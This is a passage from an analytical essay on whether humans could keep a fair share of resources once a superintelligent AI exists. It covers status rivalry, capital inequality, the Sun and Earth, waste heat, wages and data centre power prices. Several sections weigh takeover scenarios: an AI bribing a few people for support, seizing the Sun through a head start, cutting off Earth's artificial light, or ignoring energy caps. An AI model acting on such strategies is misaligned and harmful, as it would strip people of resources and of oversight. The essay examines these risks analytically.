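Later work complicates this result. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) combined Gallup's data on wellbeing and health with typical incomes in people's postal districts and metropolitan areas. Wellbeing tended to be higher in richer districts but lower in richer metropolitan areas. Richer people nearby may pay for better schools and parks, or give others hope of earning more themselves. Richer people across a city can push up the cost of living, which may explain some of the apparent envy.

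A superintelligence that made goods almost free would remove much of the ordinary cost of living. But it could not put everyone's house beside the same park, so people would still bid against each other for the best places. Sharing the human portion equally would prevent some of this competition, but it wouldn't settle who lived next to the park.

### A quadrillionaire's beach

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after AI takes over all work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. Today, a factory owner who buys more machines needs workers to run them, which raises wages and lowers the return on each extra machine. If robots can do all the work, this check on inequality disappears.

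Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and almost 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. It would be that high if 5% of people split all income equally and the rest got nothing. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

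The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the wealth gap could keep widening. If one fortune grows 1% a year faster than another, the ratio between them will increase about 21,000-fold over 1,000 years. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with the people who start richest, save the most and invest for the very long run. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement because robot factories could move to whichever country taxed them least.

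Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes another prediction, which comes from the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. If everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, every fortune grows at the same rate and today's inequality stays fixed. Under either prediction, someone who starts near the bottom has little hope of moving up by working or founding a company.

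Proponents of the abundance argument reply that even the poorest person may own a moon. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* suggests that having a hundred times more money before superintelligence may bring an already comfortable person little more than pride. That seems right for goods that robots can make. Trammell and Patel mention that "quadrillionaires" might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but ignore ordinary houses around Kansas City. Someone who owns a moon could then have every material comfort and still be unable to afford a week on that beach.

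### Buying status when objects are free

If anyone could have any object for free, a designer handbag would no longer show that its owner was rich. People who wanted to stand out would have to look for something that machines couldn't make. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects many of them to turn to products and services whose value depends on a human providing them.

Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen others couldn't buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bidding for art prints paid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many. For AI-made prints the premium was 21%, perhaps because buyers thought the AI could always make another.

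Human time is also limited in a way that robot time isn't. Eight billion people can give only eight billion hours of attention in an hour. If a rich collector hires a thousand human musicians, the musicians' other listeners have to use machines or recordings instead.

Trammell doubts that spending will shift this way on a large scale. Replying to Imas, he points out that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep creating new things to buy. He also warns against using today's billionaires to predict what ordinary people will want once they are that rich. Imas limits his claim by allowing that wages could become a smaller share of total income. His experiments show that people value exclusivity in some goods, but they can't measure how much of a far richer economy those goods would make up.

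### Would AIs be rivals?

The rivals discussed so far have all been human. If AIs stay outside people's comparison groups, their wealth need not bother anyone. Chess offers some evidence for this. A computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people still care who the best human player is. Luttmer's results also suggest that people mind most when those they mix with are richer. An AI that rebuilt the Andromeda galaxy would be harder to envy than a richer cousin, partly because people on Earth would not see the changes for 2.5 million years.

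AIs that lived among people as colleagues or companions might be harder to ignore. Some people would also mind that humans were no longer the most capable beings around. But the existence of superintelligence would cause that loss of status whether humans received half of the cosmic endowment or a trillionth.

When humans compete only with each other for status, a bigger share for humanity doesn't help. But an AI could exploit this rivalry in a negotiation. Using a tiny fraction of its resources, it could offer a few people a thousand times as much as their neighbours in return for their support. They might accept to get ahead of others, even if the extra wealth would barely make them more comfortable.

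An AI could also want status. If it wanted only to be richer than humans, it could leave them a trillionth of everything and keep its lead. But it might want to outrank other AIs. Suppose two AIs each own half of the endowment and each cares only about owning more than the other. If only one gives humans a trillionth from its half, it drops to second place, so even a trillionth is a large sacrifice for that AI. They could agree to give equal amounts, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

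There is little reason to assume that AIs will want status in the human sense. When Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell in 2026, Imas pointed out that very rich people have often sought admiration from their peers and community. Patel replied that a few agents who want to accumulate without limit, for whatever reason, could come to dominate the economy because they would save and grow the most. These agents might be AIs, or humans whose AIs did the work. An AI that doesn't care about status could still compete fiercely for a beach on behalf of a status-seeking owner.

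AIs could easily outbid humans for unique objects. If humans together own a trillionth of all resources, an AI that owns the rest could spend a billionth of its holdings and offer a thousand times everything humans have. An AI that wanted to study a painting could scan it and leave the original in the museum, so a conflict would arise only if it wanted the original. A human who sold it the painting would at least be paid, but everyone else might lose the chance to see it. Earth is a much more important unique object, and an AI might want it for reasons unrelated to status.

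### More ladders to climb

People can compete for rank in different areas. Someone who owns an ordinary moon can be the best singer in their choir or the most trusted person in their family. The open thread on Astral Codex Ten describes a possible future in which people who help humanity through the arrival of superintelligence have lasting fame, which money couldn't buy. It also describes wealth as only one kind of inequality that might become permanent.

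When people are ranked in many separate groups, more of them can be near the top of at least one. Suppose a person belongs to *m* groups of 100 people, and their rank in each is random and independent of the others. Their chance of being in the top ten in at least one group is 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which is 10% with one group, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. If people care most about the groups where they do well, most of them can feel successful, even though the average rank in every group is still the middle.

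People also often compare themselves with those around them, which makes a distant trillionaire less important. Abundance could make local groups easier to form, because people who didn't need a job or a cheap house could live wherever they felt respected.

These replies have limits. Talents tend to go together, so the same person may come near the top of many status ladders. People also rank the ladders themselves, so the champion of an obscure game may still envy a famous footballer, and people can't simply decide what to admire. Even so, separate ladders are a good answer to much of the worry about status. They also reduce competition for some unique things, since not everyone wants the same painting or beach.

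### Political authority has one ladder

A person who loses a contest for status can often find status in another group, but a shared political decision applies to them whichever group they choose. Suppose a government has to decide whether AIs may vote, or who may launch probes to other galaxies. Chairing the local gardening club gives someone no extra say in that decision. Caring less about politics may make them happier, but the outcome will still apply to them.

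Space would allow many self-governing settlements, so people could leave one whose laws they disliked. But someone would still have to settle disputes between settlements and decide which rules applied to all of them. Even a settlement with an excellent democracy would be subject to any more powerful authority that claimed the right to dissolve it.

Authority also differs from wealth in that a small share of it can be worthless. If votes follow resources and one AI controls 51% of them, humans with the other 49% lose every majority vote on which they and the AI disagree, just as they would with a trillionth. But a constitution could separate authority from wealth by letting humans block certain decisions even if they owned almost nothing, much as a poor citizen today has the same vote as a billionaire.

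Trammell and Patel want both wealth and "real power" to remain widely spread. They suggest that people whose labour is no longer needed could still have some influence because they could cause serious damage, for example with biological weapons. A reader objects that such weapons endanger humans far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and would give that state a reason to keep the human population small. The threat would also be a poor basis for a vote that everyone is meant to share peacefully.

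Competition over authority may not fade as people get richer. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that some people value wealth because it gives them political, philosophical or religious influence, and that competition for this influence can become an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe. He also expected AI-run political systems to win out over the alternatives once they were much more efficient.

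An AI could lose far more by sharing authority than by sharing resources. Suppose humans had a veto over what an AI with linear preferences did with the other galaxies, and there was a 1% chance that they would block it from using any of them. The AI would lose about 1% of the endowment on average, ten billion times as much as it would lose by giving humans a trillionth. So an AI that would readily leave every human a fortune might still refuse to give them a say over the rest.

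## Why Earth and the Sun cannot be replaced by distant stars

A trillionth of the cosmic endowment is about 400 million stars, but which stars people get matters a great deal. People on Earth can't use the light of another galaxy, and an AI that has only begun to build can do far more with the Sun than with a star it will reach in a million years. The abundance argument leaves out these differences by treating all stars as interchangeable.

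### Too far away to use at home

Light from the Sun reaches Earth in a little over eight minutes. Light from Proxima Centauri, the next-nearest star, takes 4.25 years, and light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years. Nothing travels faster than light, so anyone who orders something from Proxima Centauri has to wait at least eight and a half years for it, and an order from Andromeda takes at least five million years.

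Even if deliveries travelled at the speed of light, a person with a hundred years left to live could order goods only from places within 50 light years, a region with roughly a thousand stars. For someone who stays on Earth, a share of the solar system therefore matters far more than a share of the universe. A billionth of the Sun's output, divided equally among everyone alive, would give each person 46 megawatts, but nothing they ordered from Andromeda would arrive in their lifetime.

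The owner of a distant star could try to beam its power to Earth, but beams spread as they travel. An infrared laser at Proxima Centauri would need an aperture about 8 kilometres wide to focus its beam on an area the size of Earth, which an advanced civilisation could probably build. A laser in Andromeda would need an aperture more than three times as wide as the Sun, and its operators would have to predict where Earth would be in 2.5 million years.

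Settlers may also have no reason to send anything back to Earth. *The Dead Cradle Theory* compares Earth to London and Constantinople, which flourished because certain forces kept resources flowing in from their empires. The essay argues that all of these forces fail in space.

Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, doubts that large numbers of people could move to other stars, because planets as habitable as Earth may be rare and very far apart. A superintelligence might overcome this, and people who ran as software could travel as data, but neither helps someone who wants to stay. That person could sell their claim to distant stars, as many people do in *AI 2040*. The buyer would still have to pay with something on or near Earth, so sellers together could never receive more than the solar system can provide.

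### A planet with a history

Earth is the only planet where anyone has found life, and nearly everything humans have made is on it. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) count just five interstellar probes.

An AI with plenty of stars could build copies of Earth, and people who only wanted somewhere pleasant to live might be happy on one. But a copy would not have Earth's history, just as a replica of Rome would not be the city where the Romans lived. Copying the living world would also require recording what is in it first. Biologists have named about two million species and think there are several million more, so an AI that wrecked the biosphere early would destroy species that nobody had recorded.

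### Why energy is worth more at the start

Suppose an AI's industry doubles every year. If the AI gets one extra power station now and reinvests everything it produces, it will have 1,024 in ten years. So it would rather have one now than a thousand in ten years.

This gives an AI a use for things it would later find trivial. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares guesses that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, and suggests that an AI could use this energy to speed up its expansion. Burning all the carbon in living things would release as much energy as the world economy now uses in about 30 years. Christiano considers the gain from burning the biosphere negligible compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

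Humanity's energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's total output. That would take 44 years if industry doubled every year, and less than four if it doubled every month. Growth then slows abruptly, because the next star is more than four light years away. An AI that spreads in all directions near the speed of light doubles the volume it occupies each time it gets 26% further from home. After a thousand years, the next doubling takes about 260 years. An early start therefore gives a large advantage only while industry is still filling the solar system.

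The Sun is by far the largest resource available in that period. It has 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and nearly all the mass within four light years. An AI might want the matter as well as the light, since the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory depend on how much mass and energy it contains. Pulling the Sun apart would take about as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years, but its own hydrogen could supply that energy. Fusing one kilogram releases enough to lift about 3,000 kilograms off the surface. Some people expect an advanced AI to consume most of the Sun within 10,000 years, though nobody has a detailed design for doing it.

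Even an AI in no hurry has a reason to enclose the Sun. According to *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022), a mirrored shell some distance above the Sun's surface would make the Sun swell, cool at its centre and burn more slowly, and so last far longer. The shell would also block sunlight from reaching Earth.

### How a head start could become permanent

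Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a country with a temporary lead in technology. If the country used that lead to take over the solar system, it would control more than 99.9% of all resources in use, and it could then plausibly take control of everything beyond. The essay is about rival countries, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI with a lead over humans.

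It leaves open whether the leader would get everything. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the grab. But even a proportional share could make a lead permanent. A country that had 90% of world output because of better technology would normally lose ground once there was little left to invent. If it had already taken 90% of the solar system, the others would never catch up, even if they copied every invention.

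The leader's share of the Sun's output depends on how many times industry doubles during its head start. Suppose two parties grow equally fast and one starts a year earlier. If industry doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large as the other, so it has two-thirds of the Sun's output once all of it is claimed. If industry doubles every month, the leader has 99.98%.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a full Dyson swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build. It also estimates that if one party spent $500 million on starting a swarm and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade the rival's collectors.

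One commenter objects that nobody with the technology would wait a year to start, because that would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. A one-month lead would barely matter if industry doubled once a year. Another commenter says today's space research is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory. Both objections are reasonable, but the first helps humans only if they have loyal AIs that can keep pace.

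### Humans keep Earth and the AI takes the rest

The most common proposal for sharing space is to draw a line around Earth or the solar system. Baum and Owe suggest preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life already here and converting the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. They argue that people who want to preserve things and people who want to improve them would each get nearly everything they want, and would have less reason to go to war. If the conversion went wrong and filled the universe with something worthless, Earth would probably survive. They admit they can't definitively answer someone who thinks Earth should be improved as well.

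*Sanctuary for Humans* argues on different grounds for reserving Earth or the solar system for humans. People find it hard to think clearly about what the universe should contain if the answer might exclude them, and a guaranteed refuge would remove that pressure. The essay presents one star system as a small sacrifice for better decisions about all the others.

Both proposals assume that humans are in charge, but an AI and humans could agree on the same dividing line. What the AI would give up depends heavily on when the agreement takes effect. The table assumes a patient AI that has no rivals and travels at half the speed of light.

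| What humans keep | Part of the endowment the AI gives up if it must leave at the outset | If it leaves after launching its probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻⁹ (a delay of a month to ten years) | About 10⁻²⁶ |
| The solar system | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The Milky Way | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For the Milky Way, the middle column is for an AI that starts again in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light years away. Giving up Earth alone is awkward early on because all the existing factories, power stations and chips are there. The ten-year figure is for an AI that leaves with a thousandth of its equipment and then doubles its industry every year.

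A patient AI could accept any of these losses if it had even a small reason to. But an AI that valued everything 1% less for each year of waiting would lose about 8% of everything it cared about by traveling to another star. If a rival stayed behind and used the Sun, the AI that left could lose nearly everything.

### Would an AI want Earth itself?

Earth's matter alone is a weak reason for an AI to want the planet. Harry lists the masses of the planets and the energy needed to lift material off them. Earth holds nearly half of the rocky matter in the solar system, excluding the remote Oort cloud and anything mixed into the Sun and the giant planets. But lifting a kilogram away from Earth takes 63 megajoules, compared with 9 for Mercury, 3 for the Moon and almost nothing for an asteroid, so an AI would sensibly mine those first.

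Whether an AI ever took Earth apart for material would depend on what it was building. The thin mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan need only half of Mercury. The partial sphere of solar panels that Peters describes would capture 4% of the Sun's output and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon alone, which is about 40% of Mercury's mass. An AI that wanted much more power from panels like these might turn to the larger planets.

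An AI could also want Earth for the industry already on it, for its record of how life began, or to keep watch on people who might build a rival. The novel *Accelerando*, which Baum and Owe mention, reverses the usual division, with advanced AIs occupying Earth and the inner solar system while humans have to move further out. An AI in a hurry might well prefer that arrangement. Even if it offered humans a million better planets in exchange, people who wanted Earth would still refuse.

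### Lighting Earth without the Sun

If humans keep Earth and the AI takes the Sun, Earth still needs light. A Dyson swarm with a gap or mirrors would provide it, as long as the Sun kept shining and the swarm was in the right place. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's result that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C.

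Harry works out how Earth could do without sunlight. In his design, reactors floating deep in Jupiter's atmosphere fuse hydrogen and helium and beam the power to a station in space. A laser array 15 kilometres across then sends it to Earth as artificial sunlight, without the most harmful ultraviolet. Relays near Earth's orbit direct the beam so that Earth keeps its days, nights and seasons. Using his figure for the fuel's energy content, the reactors would consume about 1.3 tonnes a second to match the sunlight Earth now receives. The giant planets hold enough fuel for 9.1 million billion years.

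Mining the Sun would also weaken the gravity that holds Earth in its orbit. If the AI slowly removed half of the Sun's mass, Earth would drift out to twice its present distance. If it removed more than half very quickly, Earth would escape the Sun altogether. Mining at a much lower rate could help Earth. In Harry's simulation, removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year slows the Sun's brightening and keeps Earth in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But an AI that wanted the whole Sun within 10,000 years would have to remove mass four million times faster.

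An AI could probably keep Earth habitable without the Sun, but the people living there would depend on whoever controlled the artificial light. If an agreement gave humans Earth but no right to the Sun, or to a giant planet and the machinery for using it, the AI could cut off their light.

### Waiting out the rivalry

An optimist can reply that the two sides compete for the Sun only briefly, which suggests that the AI could lease it. The AI needs the Sun for a few decades, until its probes are on their way, and humans need only a tiny part of the light during that time. A patient AI that went to another star first would lose about as much as 34 galaxies are worth to it, so it should be willing to give up a great deal to use the Sun instead. People who stay on Earth could use a finished Dyson swarm, though they have no use for 34 galaxies. The AI could leave Earth its daylight throughout,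 launch its probes, and then hand over the Sun with the swarm still in place.

The lease makes sense if the AI is patient and only collects light. An AI can't return species it has driven to extinction or matter it has sent to other galaxies. Leasing to AIs that were racing each other would be worse, because each would gain by taking Earth's light and materials while the race lasted. Even a single AI would have almost all the industry in the solar system by the end of the lease, so humans would have no way to make it leave.

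Everyone could also wait before the growth begins. Forethought suggests restricting the grabbing of space resources only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. That leaves little time to negotiate, because if the space economy doubled every year from then and Earth's stayed the same size, the space economy would be larger within seven years. A patient AI would lose only two billionths of the endowment by pausing for ten years, and humans could use the time to agree on who gets the Sun. But each side would have to be able to check that the other had stopped, because a hidden factory that doubled every month would grow about four thousandfold in a year.

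## Competition for energy, heat and land on Earth

Until industry spreads into space, humans and AI have to share Earth. A claim to distant stars won't provide farmland or keep cities cool. But even if AI did every job better, people might still earn enough from work to buy the resources they need on Earth without relying on anyone's generosity.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

This hope rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each specialises in whatever it does best relative to its other options. MIRI gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

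| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is bigger in buns. So it makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hotdogs, Sylvania makes the other 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both end up with the same food for less work.

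The example assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose Freedonia could copy its workers, as an AI can copy itself. If it seized Sylvania's kitchens and put copies to work there for the same 45 hours, it would get 75 extra hotdogs without handing over any buns, whereas trading saves it one hour. MIRI makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived there.

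### The case for well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could still do very well from trade. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, he imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive with patients, but every hour it spends on them means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the human doctor.

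Technologists often reply that computing will become so cheap that nobody will bother to hire humans. Smith answers that plentiful AI would also make society richer, and a richer society would want more of whatever AI does best, so there would always be more valuable uses for AI than work humans could do. If average income reached $10 million a year, he suggests, people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

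This works only if something limits the number of AIs without also limiting humans. Smith thinks computing power could be that limit, because chips are hard to make and human brains don't need them. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law.

Energy and land are different because people need them too. Suppose the land and energy that support the human doctor could instead run one more unit of AI. That AI would produce $2,000 an hour as an engineer, so its owner could outbid her for the land and energy. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but her $200 an hour would no longer pay for her food and home.

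Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were still better at pulling carts than at anything else they could do, so they never lost their comparative advantage. According to Noahpinion, the scarce resources were city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after the horses, and both became more valuable in other uses. Food was less of a problem because it was getting cheaper.

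Markets have also moved resources away from people to richer buyers far away. Smith mentions the spread of cash crops in India, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. But unlike horses, people can vote and own property, and Smith expects most governments to step in before AI starves anyone.

### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers an AI that can do every job a person can. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years.

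Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is *a* × *Y* / *L*. AIs that can do any job count as labour, so when their numbers grow faster than output, the wage falls.

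The table shows the effect when technology is unchanged and the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. These exponents are only illustrative.

| What grows a thousandfold | Growth in output | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 63 times | 6% |
| Labour and capital | 501 times | 50% |
| Labour, capital and land | 1,000 times | 100% |

Barnett thinks the scenario in the top row could happen soon after such an AI arrives, because computers are easier to multiply than railways. He also thinks AI could invent things fast enough to outweigh this. In the middle row, technology would only have to double to restore the old wage, so wages might rise for many years.

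He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding more AIs to a fixed amount of land and energy pushes wages down. Resources from space would help only if they came into use as fast as the AIs multiplied.

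In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. The number of AI workers, however, can keep growing at wages too low to feed a person. A field turns less than 1% of the sunlight falling on it into food, while a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. Land that feeds one person at 100 watts could therefore supply at least 2 kilowatts, enough to run nearly three of the 700-watt chips that Shulman compares to a human brain, day and night.

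Barnett sees several things that could keep wages up, including laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to deal with a person. He also stresses that people's welfare does not depend only on wages. They could live comfortably on dividends, state benefits or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they will. His forecast is a reason to worry about people whose only income comes from work, and it makes people's claims on income from capital much more important.

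Barnett and Smith both accept that comparative advantage would still exist and that it wouldn't save human wages if AIs could outbid people for the energy and land they need. Smith thinks a shortage of chips may prevent that, while Barnett expects the supply of chips to grow until land or energy runs short.

### A limit on AI's energy

In March 2024 Steve Newman, a software engineer, asked Smith why a ruler who cared only about wealth would keep feeding people when the same resources could build more chip factories, which would soon pay for themselves. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. In their emails, published as Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Smith says that whether it could happen depends on the technology, but that a single rule limiting the energy that goes to data centres would prevent it. He also likes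 the idea of nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska does with some of its oil money.

Smith emphasised this more when he reposted his essay on Noahpinion in 2026. In the new introduction, he writes that the economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy". He wants laws that keep enough of both for people, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders supports.

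Smith's argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't apply to humans, and a legal cap would create one. Companies would probably obey the cap, but an AI powerful enough to ignore governments might not. A tiny share of what such an AI controlled on Earth would be worth very little to people.

### How much heat Earth can take

Even unlimited cheap energy wouldn't end the competition, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount back into space. If industry adds more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too.

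Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. If *P* is the absorbed sunlight and *Q* is the added heat, Earth's radiating temperature, now 255 K, is multiplied by (1 + *Q* / *P*)^¼. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, all of which the table treats as added heat.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | Added heat per square metre | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 | 0.04 W | 0.01 K |
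| 100 times today's | 6.6 | 4 W | 1 K |
| 1,000 times today's | 10 | 39 W | 10 K |
| 6,000 times today's | 12.6 | 235 W | 48 K |

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air also traps about 4 watts per square metre, so using 100 times as much energy would have a comparable effect. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Feedbacks raise the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide from about 1 K to about 3 K and would amplify the warming from waste heat too.

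Energy use would take about 230 years to increase a hundredfold if it grew by 2% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Industry has to double 44 times before it uses the Sun's whole output, so an AI that did all its growing on Earth would make the planet dangerously hot in the first quarter of those doublings.

Under this limit, the abundance argument no longer holds, because a tiny share of the energy would not be enough for humanity. Suppose humans and AI agreed to stop at 100 times today's energy use. A 1% share would give humans exactly what they have now. A trillionth would give all of humanity 2 kilowatts, less than the average person uses today. Even a large share wouldn't protect people if the AI broke the agreement, because its waste heat would warm their cities too. Computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so a hotter planet would be less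 of a threat to the AI.

How much heat energy use adds to Earth depends heavily on the source. Fusion reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel, and power beamed from space brings in energy that would have missed Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly move heat that would have arrived anyway. They add some heat when they cover pale sand, which reflects more light than they do, but very little when they cover dark ground or sea.

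Solar panels take up land instead. A panel that is 20% efficient produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 times today's energy use would take 50 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of all the world's farmland. Supplying 1,000 times today's use would take about the area of Earth's surface, including the oceans.

A sunshade in space could cancel some of the warming, but crops would lose the light it blocked. It would have to block about 1.7% of sunlight to offset the warming in the hundredfold case and 17% in the thousandfold case. An AI that wanted to keep Earth comfortable would do better to move its industry into space early and accept slightly slower growth.

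### Data centres and household bills

Today's data centres are far below the heat limit. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. That is an average of 22 gigawatts, about a thousandth of the energy humanity uses. The report's main forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of the national total, and its forecasts range from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours.

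If people feel the competition at all, they feel it through their electricity bills, and researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrival of data centres from 2010 to 2024 raised household rates by 2.1% on average. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities, and estimate that the data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase in that period (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more.

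In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a 2026 study for the Electric Power Research Institute, Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 lowered household rates by about 6%. Because companies may build where power is already cheap, they based their estimate on a 1947 plan for America's interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables later followed those roads and attracted data centres, but the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once population and economic activity are taken into account. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared whole utility areas in the state and found no statistically significant effect on bills.

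These results are compatible. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations, so a large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing those fixed costs. But when the grid is short of capacity, the new customer pushes prices up. As with wages, the effect depends on whether the supply of an input can expand to meet demand.

Electricity capacity shows signs of becoming scarce. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia, and they expect the national figure to reach 12.3% by 2028. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when needed. Utility Dive reports that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions. The latest auction, in July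 2026, reached the price cap, though PJM (2026) notes that many customers have contracts that shield them from that price.

Watten and colleagues warn that their finding comes from a period of fairly modest construction and may not hold for the much larger AI build-out. The averages also hide differences between households. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

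### Machines or the companies that own them

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and sided against data centres in all but one. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and others banned all data centres. Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and how much land the sites take up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also describes anger about pollution.

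Some of these complaints would apply to any AI, because a server farm needs land and power whether a company, a government or the AI itself controls it. If the local grid has no spare capacity, power used to run chips isn't available to heat homes. So the votes are evidence that people and computers already compete for physical resources in some places, and that people object long before the competition causes hunger.

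Other complaints are about companies and politicians. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes campaigns in Texas against a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. One organiser contrasts that cost with the closure of local schools. A state could repeal such an exemption without shutting down any data centres.

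According to Nordqvist, Rana and his co-authors found no discernible rise in electricity prices from data centres linked to the major technology companies, but did find one from centres that rent space to other businesses. Some companies have promised to cover the costs they cause. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it will pay for any increase in consumer electricity prices due to its data centres.

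Companies buy this electricity to serve their customers, who probably include many of the people who voted for the bans. Today's AI systems aren't buying it for themselves, so the disputes provide little evidence of how an AI with its own aims would treat human neighbours. Humans also had an unusually strong position in these disputes, because a company that loses a local vote normally has to build elsewhere.

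### Moving the computers into orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the problem by putting data centres in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, with two test satellites to follow by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip that month. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

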